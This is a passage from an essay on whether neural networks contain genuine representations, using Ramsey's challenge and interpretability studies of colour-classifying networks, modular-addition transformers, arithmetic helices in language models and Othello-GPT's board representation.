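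We can also interpret part of a fan-in on its own. In the illustration, we can tell from the red unit's last two weights, 0 and 2, that red cards reflect more light in the fourth band than in the third. A single weight is uninformative, because 2 is only large or small compared with other weights. A fan-in can therefore be divided much like a street map, into regions that each preserve the relations within them.

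The illustrative network also passes the test of separate effect. If we remove its red unit, red cards no longer activate anything, and green and blue cards produce the same activity as before. O'Brien and Opie removed no units from their trained networks, so the separate effect is only a plausible guess there. The output units might combine all three hidden units, for instance by treating low activity in the red and green units as a sign of blue. Removing the red unit would then affect blue cards too.

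The effect of removing a hidden unit also depends on the method. Setting its activity to zero would differ from setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, because under the S-shaped rule the latter leaves the unit with an activity of ½, which may act as weak evidence of red in the output layer.

Morgan mentions a network that shows why interventions are needed. Lehky and Sejnowski trained it in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded to the same patterns as the "edge detectors" in the visual cortex, but an analysis of their role suggested that they helped to extract the curvature of surfaces. A plot of weights, like a record of responses, can show what a unit is tuned to without showing how the rest of the network uses it.

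To recombine parts of the network, we could copy the red fan-in and its bias into another network that takes in the same wavelengths in the same order. The copied unit would respond to every spectrum as it did before, since its total doesn't depend on the other hidden units. Whether that response counts as a sign of red in the new network depends on the weights leading out of the unit, so we would need to copy or retrain those as well. This is possible in principle, but O'Brien and Opie didn't try it.

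The original five-colour networks would probably do worse on all three tests. They have only three hidden units, so some units have to help distinguish several colours, and removing one of them could disturb all of those colours.

Even a fully separable fan-in is not a task-decomposed representation in Ramsey's sense. We can describe the three-colour network as running a two-step algorithm that compares the card with three templates and then picks the best match. The hidden activities fit Ramsey's notion because they are the output of the first step and the input to the second. No unit takes a fan-in as its input or produces one as its output. Each fan-in is a template that the first step uses, and the three comparisons happen in parallel.

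### When is a detector a map?

The red unit is also a typical receptor, since it responds reliably to red cards. Ramsey accepts maps and rejects receptors, so it matters which of the two the colour network contains.

Morgan would say that the resemblance makes no difference. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity rises with the temperature, which helps the flies avoid heat. The activity levels have the same order as the temperatures, so the neurons have the matching relations that supposedly distinguish a map. Even a detector with two states has a very simple version of this match. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but Morgan sees no reason to call only the gauge a measuring instrument.

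In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga replies that this argument works only on the loosest definition of a map-like representation. He describes a cricket with a cell that switches on in response to a bat's ultrasound and is off otherwise. If the cell fired 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times, but still switched at the right moments, the cricket would escape from bats just as often, so it uses each of the two states but not the relation between them.

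One test is to weaken the match between relations while leaving the other correspondences unchanged. If the match contributes to the system's success, the system should then become less successful. Artiga says that philosophers who see map-like structure in neural networks still have to show this effect.

The illustrative red unit uses the weights −1, 0 and 2 for reflectances of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose we scramble this code, so that the weights for those reflectances are 0, 2 and −1. Each weight still corresponds to exactly one level of reflectance, but the order of the weights no longer matches the order of the levels. The fan-in is now (0, 0, 2, −1), which gives totals of 0 for a red card, 3 for a green one and 1 for a blue one. The unit has become a poor detector of red because the relations between its weights are wrong. O'Brien and Opie report no similar test in which they shuffled the weights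 of a trained network.

Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, distinguishes representations that are merely organised from those whose relations to one another also stand for something. This distinction separates the weights from the hidden activity. Honeybees indicate the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance. The dances form an *organised* family because similar dances stand for similar distances, but bees don't compare dances, and the relation between two dances doesn't stand for anything. On a map, by contrast, the gap between two dots represents the distance between two towns.

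The hidden activity of the colour network is like the dances. Similar spectra produce similar patterns, but the network produces one pattern at a time and never compares two of them. O'Brien and Opie count these patterns as structurally resembling the colours, but by Shea's standard they are only organised. A fan-in is closer to a map, because all 61 weights are present at once and the unit's total depends on their relative sizes.

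However, Shea doesn't extend his own account to weights. His main example of a map inside an animal is the set of *place cells* in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. These cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is choosing a route, and the shortest sequence corresponds to the shortest route. Shea counts the chain of active cells as the map-like representation and expressly sets aside the lasting connections that produce it, which are the rat's equivalent of weights.

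The rat's ability to run through routes before taking them is one of the things that the colour network lacks. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, sets out four conditions that many philosophers now place on map-like representations, following the work of Paweł Gładziejewski:

1. The representation has a structure similar to its target's.
2. The system can exploit the similarity.
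3. The representation can still be used when nothing connects it causally to the target.
4. Its use allows errors to be detected.

A fan-in plausibly meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only in part. The red fan-in keeps its shape after the training cards are removed, but the network can use it only when a new spectrum arrives. The fourth condition is not met after training, because nothing in the network then detects wrong answers. During training, the corrections depend on answers that people provide.

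Artiga's discussion of insects suggests that these failures may not be decisive. Some insects store a snapshot of the view from a food source and later move to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what they see. Artiga accepts that this *template matching* meets a demanding definition of map-like representation, which requires part of the system to respond to the relation and to perform several mathematical operations on the representations. The definition doesn't require the system to use the representations independently of the current input. A fan-in is also a template, but the network uses the result of its comparison to pick a label, while the insect uses it to steer.

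Artiga also doubts that stricter definitions help the map theorist much. A rat's map may be a clear case of representation because the rat can plan with it, not because its structure matches what it maps, since simple detectors have matching structure too. This is a reasonable worry about calling a fan-in a representation *because* it matches its target.

If matching and use are enough for representation, then an ordinary door lock represents its key. The heights of its pins match the notches on the right key, and this match explains why that key opens the door and others don't. Antibodies, which Ramsey gives as an example of receptors that represent nothing, bind to germs because of a similar fit. It is hard to find a principle that admits the fan-in and the groove but excludes the lock. Unlike the lock, a fan-in responds by degrees and summarises many cards, none of which need have exactly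 the average spectrum, but these differences only make it more sophisticated.

Ramsey may accept that many things count as representations. According to Morgan, Ramsey has agreed in correspondence that the daily clocks inside plants might count as map-like representations, because his test is whether a system uses a structure as an internal surrogate. By that test, O'Brien and Opie's fan-ins have a good claim to be representations. Anyone who wants "representation" to distinguish minds from locks will need a stricter standard, which the colour network doesn't meet.

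### Deep networks as scientific models

Philosophers of science have had a related argument about much larger networks, which researchers now use to predict things such as the weather and the shapes of proteins. They ask whether such a network represents the system it predicts and, if so, whether its parts represent parts of that system.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the *functional* sense, which is common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal mechanism that has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps a system reach a goal. Duede thinks it trivial that deep networks have representations in this sense, although Ramsey's challenge is meant to show that it isn't. In the *relational* sense, which Duede's question is about, a model represents a target because it corresponds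 to or resembles it in some relevant way.

He places models on a scale from fine-grained to idealised. At the fine-grained end, most parts of a model have a meaning in terms of the target. In a simple linear model that predicts a basketball player's points from height and weight, for example, each coefficient is the amount the prediction changes per unit of height or weight. Models at the idealised end include *lattice gas automata*, which imitate a flowing liquid with points on a grid that change in discrete steps. The grid reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but treating its edges and points as parts of a real liquid would lead to false conclusions.

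Duede argues that deep networks represent their targets because their inputs and outputs correspond to measurable features of the world. A network turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of transformations, but he finds no good evidence that individual units, layers or weights correspond to individual aspects of the target. He concludes that scientists are justified in treating a deep network only as a highly idealised model. This conclusion rests on the evidence available in 2023, so better evidence about the parts could change it.

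The three-colour network is a fine-grained model by Duede's standard. If O'Brien and Opie have read the fan-ins correctly, all three hidden units and the 183 weights leading into them can be interpreted in terms of coloured cards. So a trained network need not represent its target only as a whole.

But their method of reading weights can't be applied directly to most layers of a deep network. They could plot a fan-in against wavelength because they knew which wavelength each input unit stood for. In the second hidden layer of a deep network, a fan-in consists of weights from other hidden units, which have no assigned meaning, so the horizontal axis of the plot has no labels. To read the second layer, we first have to find out what the units in the first layer represent, and the same applies to each later layer.

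Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is even more sceptical than Duede. He thinks generic deep networks, which researchers apply to a problem without building in much theory about it, don't yet count as scientific representations. He argues in part that individual neurons often respond to confusing mixtures of features, and that the weights may have no meaning in terms of the target.

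Kieval is replying in part to the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2023 that deep networks represent in the same way as simple "toy" models. As Kieval reports her view, a toy model can differ greatly from its target and still represent it, because representation depends on how scientists interpret and use the model. Kieval agrees that interpretation matters but thinks it is missing with deep networks. People who reason with a toy model treat its parts as standing for parts of the world and work out what follows, whereas users of a deep network usually just run it and accept the answer.

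Kieval is right about the difference in practice, but it is less clear that this difference settles the question. On one family of theories, which he calls *deflationary*, a model represents its target if scientists can justify the conclusions they draw from it, and its parts need no special relation to the world. He worries that a deep network would then qualify too easily. His solution is to look at the network's design. If researchers choose an architecture because of what they already know about the target, they have some reason to trust that the trained network has picked up real structure. For example, a chemist might build a network whose predictions can't change when the molecule rotates. This design would justify treating the network as a representation of molecules, but the chemist couldn't learn from it what any particular weight stands for.

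Kieval also says that techniques for looking inside trained networks are "directed at the wrong target", because they explain the network and not the part of the world that it models. These techniques include *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers used to predict some property from a network's activations, and *activation patching*, which replaces some activations with those from a different input to see how the output changes.

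That is a fair complaint for a scientist who wants to learn about colour, but it doesn't apply to Ramsey's challenge, which is about whether the system itself uses a state as a representation. Kieval himself says that the network, not the human inquirer, is the user of a deep network's internal representations. Whether a fan-in guides the sorting of cards is a fact about the network, and we can establish it by changing the fan-in and seeing which cards end up in the wrong pile.

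## A network that adds numbers by rotating around a circle

Past the first layer, weights connect units whose meaning nobody knows in advance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) overcame this obstacle in a small network that does *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The researchers found that the network adds two numbers using a short algorithm based on trigonometry.

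Their network is a *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. It turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, its *embedding*. An *attention* layer then copies information about *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign, mixing it in proportions that depend on the inputs. A layer of 512 hidden units processes the mixture. An output layer then gives each of the 113 answers a score, or *logit*, and the network picks the answer with the highest one.

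There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

### Three steps around a circle

The first step places each number on a circle. The embedding turns *a* into two values:

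(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, which sets how far the point moves when *a* goes up by one.

The second step combines the points for *a* and *b* into a point for their sum, using the rules for adding angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

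The third step compares this point with the point for every possible answer *c*:

logit of *c* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

With a modulus of 6 and a frequency of 1, we can do this by hand. Each number is then 60° further round the circle than the one before it. To add 4 and 5, we start with their coordinates:

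- 4 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866.
- 5 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866.

The second step gives the coordinates of the sum:

- cosine: (−0.5)(0.5) − (−0.866)(−0.866) = −0.25 − 0.75 = −1
- sine: (−0.866)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which is the place of the number 3, and 9 does leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. The third step gives these logits:

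| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With a modulus of 113, the right answer stands out much less. At frequency 14, adding one moves a point by 14/113 of a turn. Eight moves make 112/113 of a turn, so a number and the one 8 above it are only about 3° apart. The right answer gets a logit of 1, and an answer off by 8 gets 0.998.

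A single frequency leaves several close candidates, so the network adds the logits from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which rules out the wrong ones. For the answer that is wrong by 8, the five logits are 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five frequencies count equally, the total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

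The embedding could use any of 56 distinct frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found only six of appreciable strength. The later layers use just five of these. The weights between the hidden units and the logits can be combined into one table of 113 × 512 numbers. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this table with an error of less than 0.55%.

If these ten patterns carry out the third step, the hidden units must supply the coordinates of the sum. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured the hidden activity along the ten directions to which the patterns respond. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found

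44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

which is very nearly a multiple of the first identity. Along each of the ten directions, the predicted function of *a* + *b* accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

They then removed different parts of the calculation and measured the network's error, called the *loss*. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

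| What they removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.00000024 |
| every frequency in the logits except the five key ones | 0.00000007 |
| hidden activity outside the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| hidden activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost perfect, but they show that it doesn't need anything outside the key frequencies. The last row shows that the network depends on the key frequencies, and removing even one of the five raised the loss significantly.

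Four more networks, which differed from the first only in their random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it.

This is far stronger evidence than O'Brien and Opie's plots of colour templates, because it comes from changing the network as well as observing it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats the ablations as strong evidence that networks rely on these frequencies, and examines why networks learn them during training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image-generating network that does modular addition with pictures also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities, so the approach isn't confined to transformers that take in numbers as symbols.

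### A map whose points pass between steps

The circle is map-like because its points are related to each other in the same way as the numbers they represent. Adding 1 to any number turns its point by the same angle, and adding 113 returns the point to where it started. This holds even when neighbouring points don't represent consecutive numbers, as with 0 and 8 at frequency 14.

The network adds correctly because of this match. Suppose the embedding in the modulus-6 example swapped the positions of 3 and 5. The second step would then treat 3 + 1 as 5 + 1 and give 0 instead of 4. Artiga asks for this sort of failure as proof that a system uses a structural match.

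The coordinates are also task-decomposed representations. The first step produces the points for *a* and *b*, the second uses them to produce the point for the sum, and the third takes that point as input. If we don't read these values as positions of numbers, we can describe the multiplications but not explain why they produce a correct sum.

Ramsey treats map-like and task-decomposed representations as two notions, but one structure can satisfy both. For example, a street map would fit both notions if one clerk looked up the coordinates of two addresses and passed them to another clerk, who worked out the distance. In the network, the whole circle is the map, and points on it are the values passed from one step to the next.

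The embedding also weakens the disposition objection, because a later step uses its weights as data. Each number has its own input unit, and when that unit is 1 and all the others are 0, the embedding equals the weights from that unit plus a fixed amount that marks the symbol's position. The network in effect looks up a stored list of numbers, which the next step processes.

Ramsey could reply that any network with this kind of input does the same, even if its weights are random. That is true, but the later steps in this network also use the fetched values as coordinates. His objection still holds for the weights that carry out the second step, since no part of the network uses those weights as data. The network represents the numbers it adds but not the rule for adding them. His separate claim that no weights in a network encode a step looks too strong here, because ten patterns in the output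 weights carry out the third step.

The codes for individual numbers clearly pass the recombination test. The network was trained on about 3,800 sums, and it also gets almost all of the other 8,900 right. The point for 57 must therefore still represent 57 when it is paired with a number it was never paired with in training.

Each frequency contributes to every answer, much as each wheel in Kelvin's tide predictor contributes to every predicted tide. Removing one frequency therefore weakens the evidence for every answer, but the network doesn't lose the ability to compute particular sums. Each logit is a total over frequencies, so the remaining frequencies contribute the same amount as before. A full test of whether a frequency has a separate effect would rotate its point to the position for a different sum and check that its contribution to the logits changes to match. The ablations don't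 include this test, but there is little doubt about the result because the contributions simply add.

### An algorithm the network barely uses

For part of training, the network's weights held both the rotation algorithm and memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues tracked the key frequencies from the start and found three phases. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums. The circles then formed gradually, up to about pass 9,400, while the error on new sums hardly changed. That error fell sharply only afterwards, when *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks all weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

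So for thousands of passes the same weights held both a table of memorised answers and a growing general method. Selecting by frequency separates the two, but selecting individual weights would not. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account for simpler, two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the final algorithm doesn't use.

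*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which some networks trained on heavily mislabelled sums had an accuracy of only 0.40%, yet their weights still had much of the periodic structure that addition needs. The researchers extracted the position of each wave from these weights and used them to build an idealised network, which got 95.8% of sums right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

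But the idealised network used the structure much better than the original did. Someone can therefore find an almost complete algorithm in the weights of a network whose answers are nearly all wrong, which is also a reason to be careful when reading a network's parts.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and argued that these networks can carry out the second step in two ways.

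Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm above the *Clock*. It has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which a weighted sum can't do. Attention can, because it multiplies the values it copies by proportions that depend on the inputs. When they fixed these proportions, so that the network could only add the two embeddings, it learned a different algorithm, the *Pizza*.

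The Pizza finds the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. With a modulus of 6, the midpoint for 4 and 5 is (0, −0.866), and the midpoint for 1 and 2 is (0, 0.866). Both lie on the vertical line, and both sums leave a remainder of 3. To answer correctly, the network needs to find only the line and not the side of the centre. It can do this with absolute values, which hidden units that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute. The resulting logits are

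|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's logit. The distance is zero when *a* and *b* are exactly opposite each other. With a modulus of 6, the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5 all have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are 3, 5 and 1, but a single Pizza can't distinguish them. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give weak and unreliable logits.

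To see how the frequencies work together, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle from a trained Pizza network's embedding. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on sums with particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and with six it got every sum right. Different frequencies put different pairs of numbers opposite each other, so each circle can handle sums that others miss. This is better evidence of separate parts than ablation alone, because it shows that a circle still works after the others are removed.

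In the single-circle experiments, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits for each of the three main circles in the Pizza network, and the Clock formula about 75%. When the researchers moved gradually from fixed to adjustable attention, they saw a sharp change from one algorithm to the other, and they thought some networks near the boundary might use both.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34% of the single-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. So a network that adds perfectly may not contain the tidy algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

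### One algorithm behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same general method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by smaller numbers.

In the earlier example of 4 + 5 modulo 6, frequency 3 places each number half a turn from the next, so the circle shows only whether the sum is odd or even. The sum is odd, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. At frequency 2, the circle shows the sum's remainder on division by 3. That remainder is 0, so the answer must be 0 or 3. Only 3 meets both conditions. Each frequency represents a clear property of the sum, but both are needed to find the answer.

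A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller remainders of this kind, so its clues are less exact. At frequency 14, the candidates that differ from the right answer by 8, 16, 24 and so on lie near it on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*, and their proposed algorithm combines several groups to single out one answer.

They prove that when frequencies are chosen at random, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their trained networks followed this curve. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports nearly the same curve for Clock and Pizza designs. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller remainders (the remainders on division by its factors), networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that expose them.

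This unifies the algorithms at a high level but does not explain how the second step works. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) address that question in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examined what the hidden units receive from the attention layer in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Clock account predicts that the points for all input pairs lie on the edge of a circle, but in both networks the points filled a disc, as the Pizza account predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

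Some details in Nanda and colleagues' analysis fit this conclusion. They found only two attention heads, or separate copying units, that multiply as the Clock needs, each at one frequency, so the products at the other three key frequencies must come from the hidden units. The two published networks do behave differently, however. Zhong and colleagues scored the Clock network at 0.85 and the Pizza network at 0.17 on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't depend on the difference between *a* and *b*.

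*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. That is a safe description of what the network computes, but how the second step works is still disputed. The dispute doesn't affect the circular embeddings or the coordinates of the sum that the output weights use. As with Morgan's objection about the logic gates in an adder, breaking the task into steps correctly describes the values that pass between steps but may not describe what happens inside one.

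### Helices in language models

Nanda and colleagues trained their network only to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models trained on general text. When asked to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

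Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so circles alone aren't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models' activations for a number *a* fit a *helix*, a curve that goes round as it moves forward. Its ingredients are

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each *T* is a *period*, the distance after which a circle repeats. These periods suit decimal numbers. For example, in 27 + 38 = 65, the circle with period 2 shows that the sum is odd, and the circle with period 5 shows that it is a multiple of 5, so it must end in 5. The circle with period 100 and the straight component give its approximate size. Each component can therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on the others.

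To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Using the model's own activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order didn't work, so the match with numerical order matters.

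This is a direct test of separate effect, and the code for a number as a whole passes it well. But the experiment replaces the entire helix, so it doesn't show that turning one circle could change the last digit of an answer.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the end of the question. The hidden units in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one. As with modular addition, the evidence is strongest for the inputs and output of that calculation, and it doesn't rule out a method more like the Pizza algorithm.

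The number codes also work in some other tasks. The helix again did better than the general-purpose summary when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, but it did worse when the model multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5. The activations therefore probably hold further information about numbers that is needed for these tasks.

It is also unclear how many language models add in this way. The helix for the sum influenced Llama's answers less than it did the other two models' answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than with one algorithm. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, takes in each digit separately, so it would have to combine the digits of 27 before it could place the number on a helix.

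## A game board held in a network's activations

Kantamneni and Tegmark swapped a number's whole helix at once, so their experiment couldn't show whether its components work separately. A game board suits that question better because it has obvious parts, and the rules determine exactly what should follow when one part changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

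In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Here are four squares in a row, as the player to move might describe them:

empty, yours, yours, mine

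Playing on the empty square is legal, and it turns both of your discs into mine.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, about 25 million weights and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no information about the board, such as which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers excluded every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the network's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

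### Reading 64 squares

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe, or small classifier, for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. Each probe's input was the 512 activations that a layer of Othello-GPT produces at the latest move.

Li and colleagues first used linear probes, which compute one weighted sum for each possible state of a square and pick the highest. These were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, hardly better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with hidden units had an error rate of just 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was still wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from the probe's extra computing power. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, though not in a simple linear form.

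The earlier linear probes did poorly because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes with these labels were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75% with the old ones.

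A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let *x* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *x* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe that reads both values computes *ax* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

- my disc, black to move: *a* + *b* + *c* > 0
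- your disc, white to move: −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0
- my disc, white to move: *a* − *b* + *c* < 0
- your disc, black to move: −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0

Adding the first two lines gives *c* > 0, and adding the last two gives *c* < 0, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* works. At best, such a probe can recognise empty squares and guess the colour of the others. Squares are empty about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so it would score about 53 + 23.5, or 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

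The black-and-white labels had hidden the network's simple code, much as splitting 24 into its digits hides the exponents (3, 1) in 2³ × 3¹. Some of the attention heads also fit the new reading, because they attend only to every other move, and those moves all belong to one player.

Each layer has 512 activations, which is more than enough for every square to have a separate code. Each square has three possible states, which take two numbers to represent, so the whole board needs 128. These codes are directions in the activations, not individual units.

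### Changing one square

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a good example of a network that tracks a changing situation. It compares the probe results to finding seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your current game, left by whatever has been calling out the moves. But the probe results alone don't show that the network uses its board representation to predict moves. Testing that requires changing the representation and checking whether the next prediction changes.

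Li and colleagues did the equivalent as follows:

1. They ran an unfinished game through the first few layers and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. They nudged the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe reported the new colour. The network's weights stayed the same.
3. They ran the next layer. It brought in information from earlier moves, which still implied the old colour, so they made the edit again.
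4. They continued in this way to the last layer and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

How an edit should change the legal moves depends on the neighbouring squares. In the row "empty, yours, yours, mine", changing the last disc to yours makes the empty square illegal, unless another line makes it legal. Changing the middle disc to mine leaves it legal, because a move there would still trap the disc beside it. A network that only linked each square to a fixed list of moves would get many of these cases wrong.

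For an altered board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors per case, before and after the edit. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

| Experiment | Without the edit | With the edit |
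|---|---|---|
| Li: one disc, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li: one disc, board unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda: one square, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because an illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per case over Li and colleagues' 1,000 cases therefore means about 60 wrong predictions, so the network made no errors in at least 940 cases.

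These results are the clearest evidence so far that a network can use a representation one part at a time. Part reading holds strictly, since Nanda and colleagues' edit for a given square and state is the same in every game. As for separate effect, whether a particular move is legal depends only on its square and the squares in line with it, of which there are at most 27. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the legality of a move as depending on the discs across the entire board, but that is true only of the full set of legal moves. An edit to one square should therefore leave the network's predictions for at least 36 of the other 63 squares unchanged. The low error counts show that it mostly does, though they would miss small shifts in probability that don't change which moves rank highest.

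Li and colleagues accept that an edit may also change squares they meant to leave alone. They tried penalizing such changes, but the penalty didn't clearly help.

Later layers of the network can undo an edit to the board. In one illustrated example, the layer after the first edit turned the disc back to its original colour, and the disc stayed changed only after further edits. The network keeps recomputing the square from the moves, rather than storing it as a single value the way a multiplication routine stores its running total, so an experimenter who wants to change the square has to change it in several layers.

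The unreachable boards test recombination. For instance, no legal game can produce a disc that stands alone far from the others, so the training data can't have included such a position. The network's predictions still fitted these boards, with slightly fewer errors than on ordinary ones. This is a harder test than the unseen sums in modular addition, which were new pairs of numbers but otherwise ordinary.

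### A map or a list?

These results do not prove that the network represents the board as a map would. A street map represents distances between places by distances on paper. A list of 64 entries ("empty", "yours", "mine" and so on) can hold the same information about the discs without any relation between entries that mirrors the board's layout, and every edit in the table would work equally well on such a list.

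The relation that matters in Othello is being in a straight line. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had learned for the 64 squares, and those for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in a rough grid. An untrained network produced a jumbled version of this grid. Li and colleagues did not test whether disturbing the trained network's grid made its predictions worse, which is the test Artiga asks for.

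Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, criticize probes for not showing how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and looked for a single linear transformation to map one model's activations onto another's. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without matched examples to start from. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but this rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

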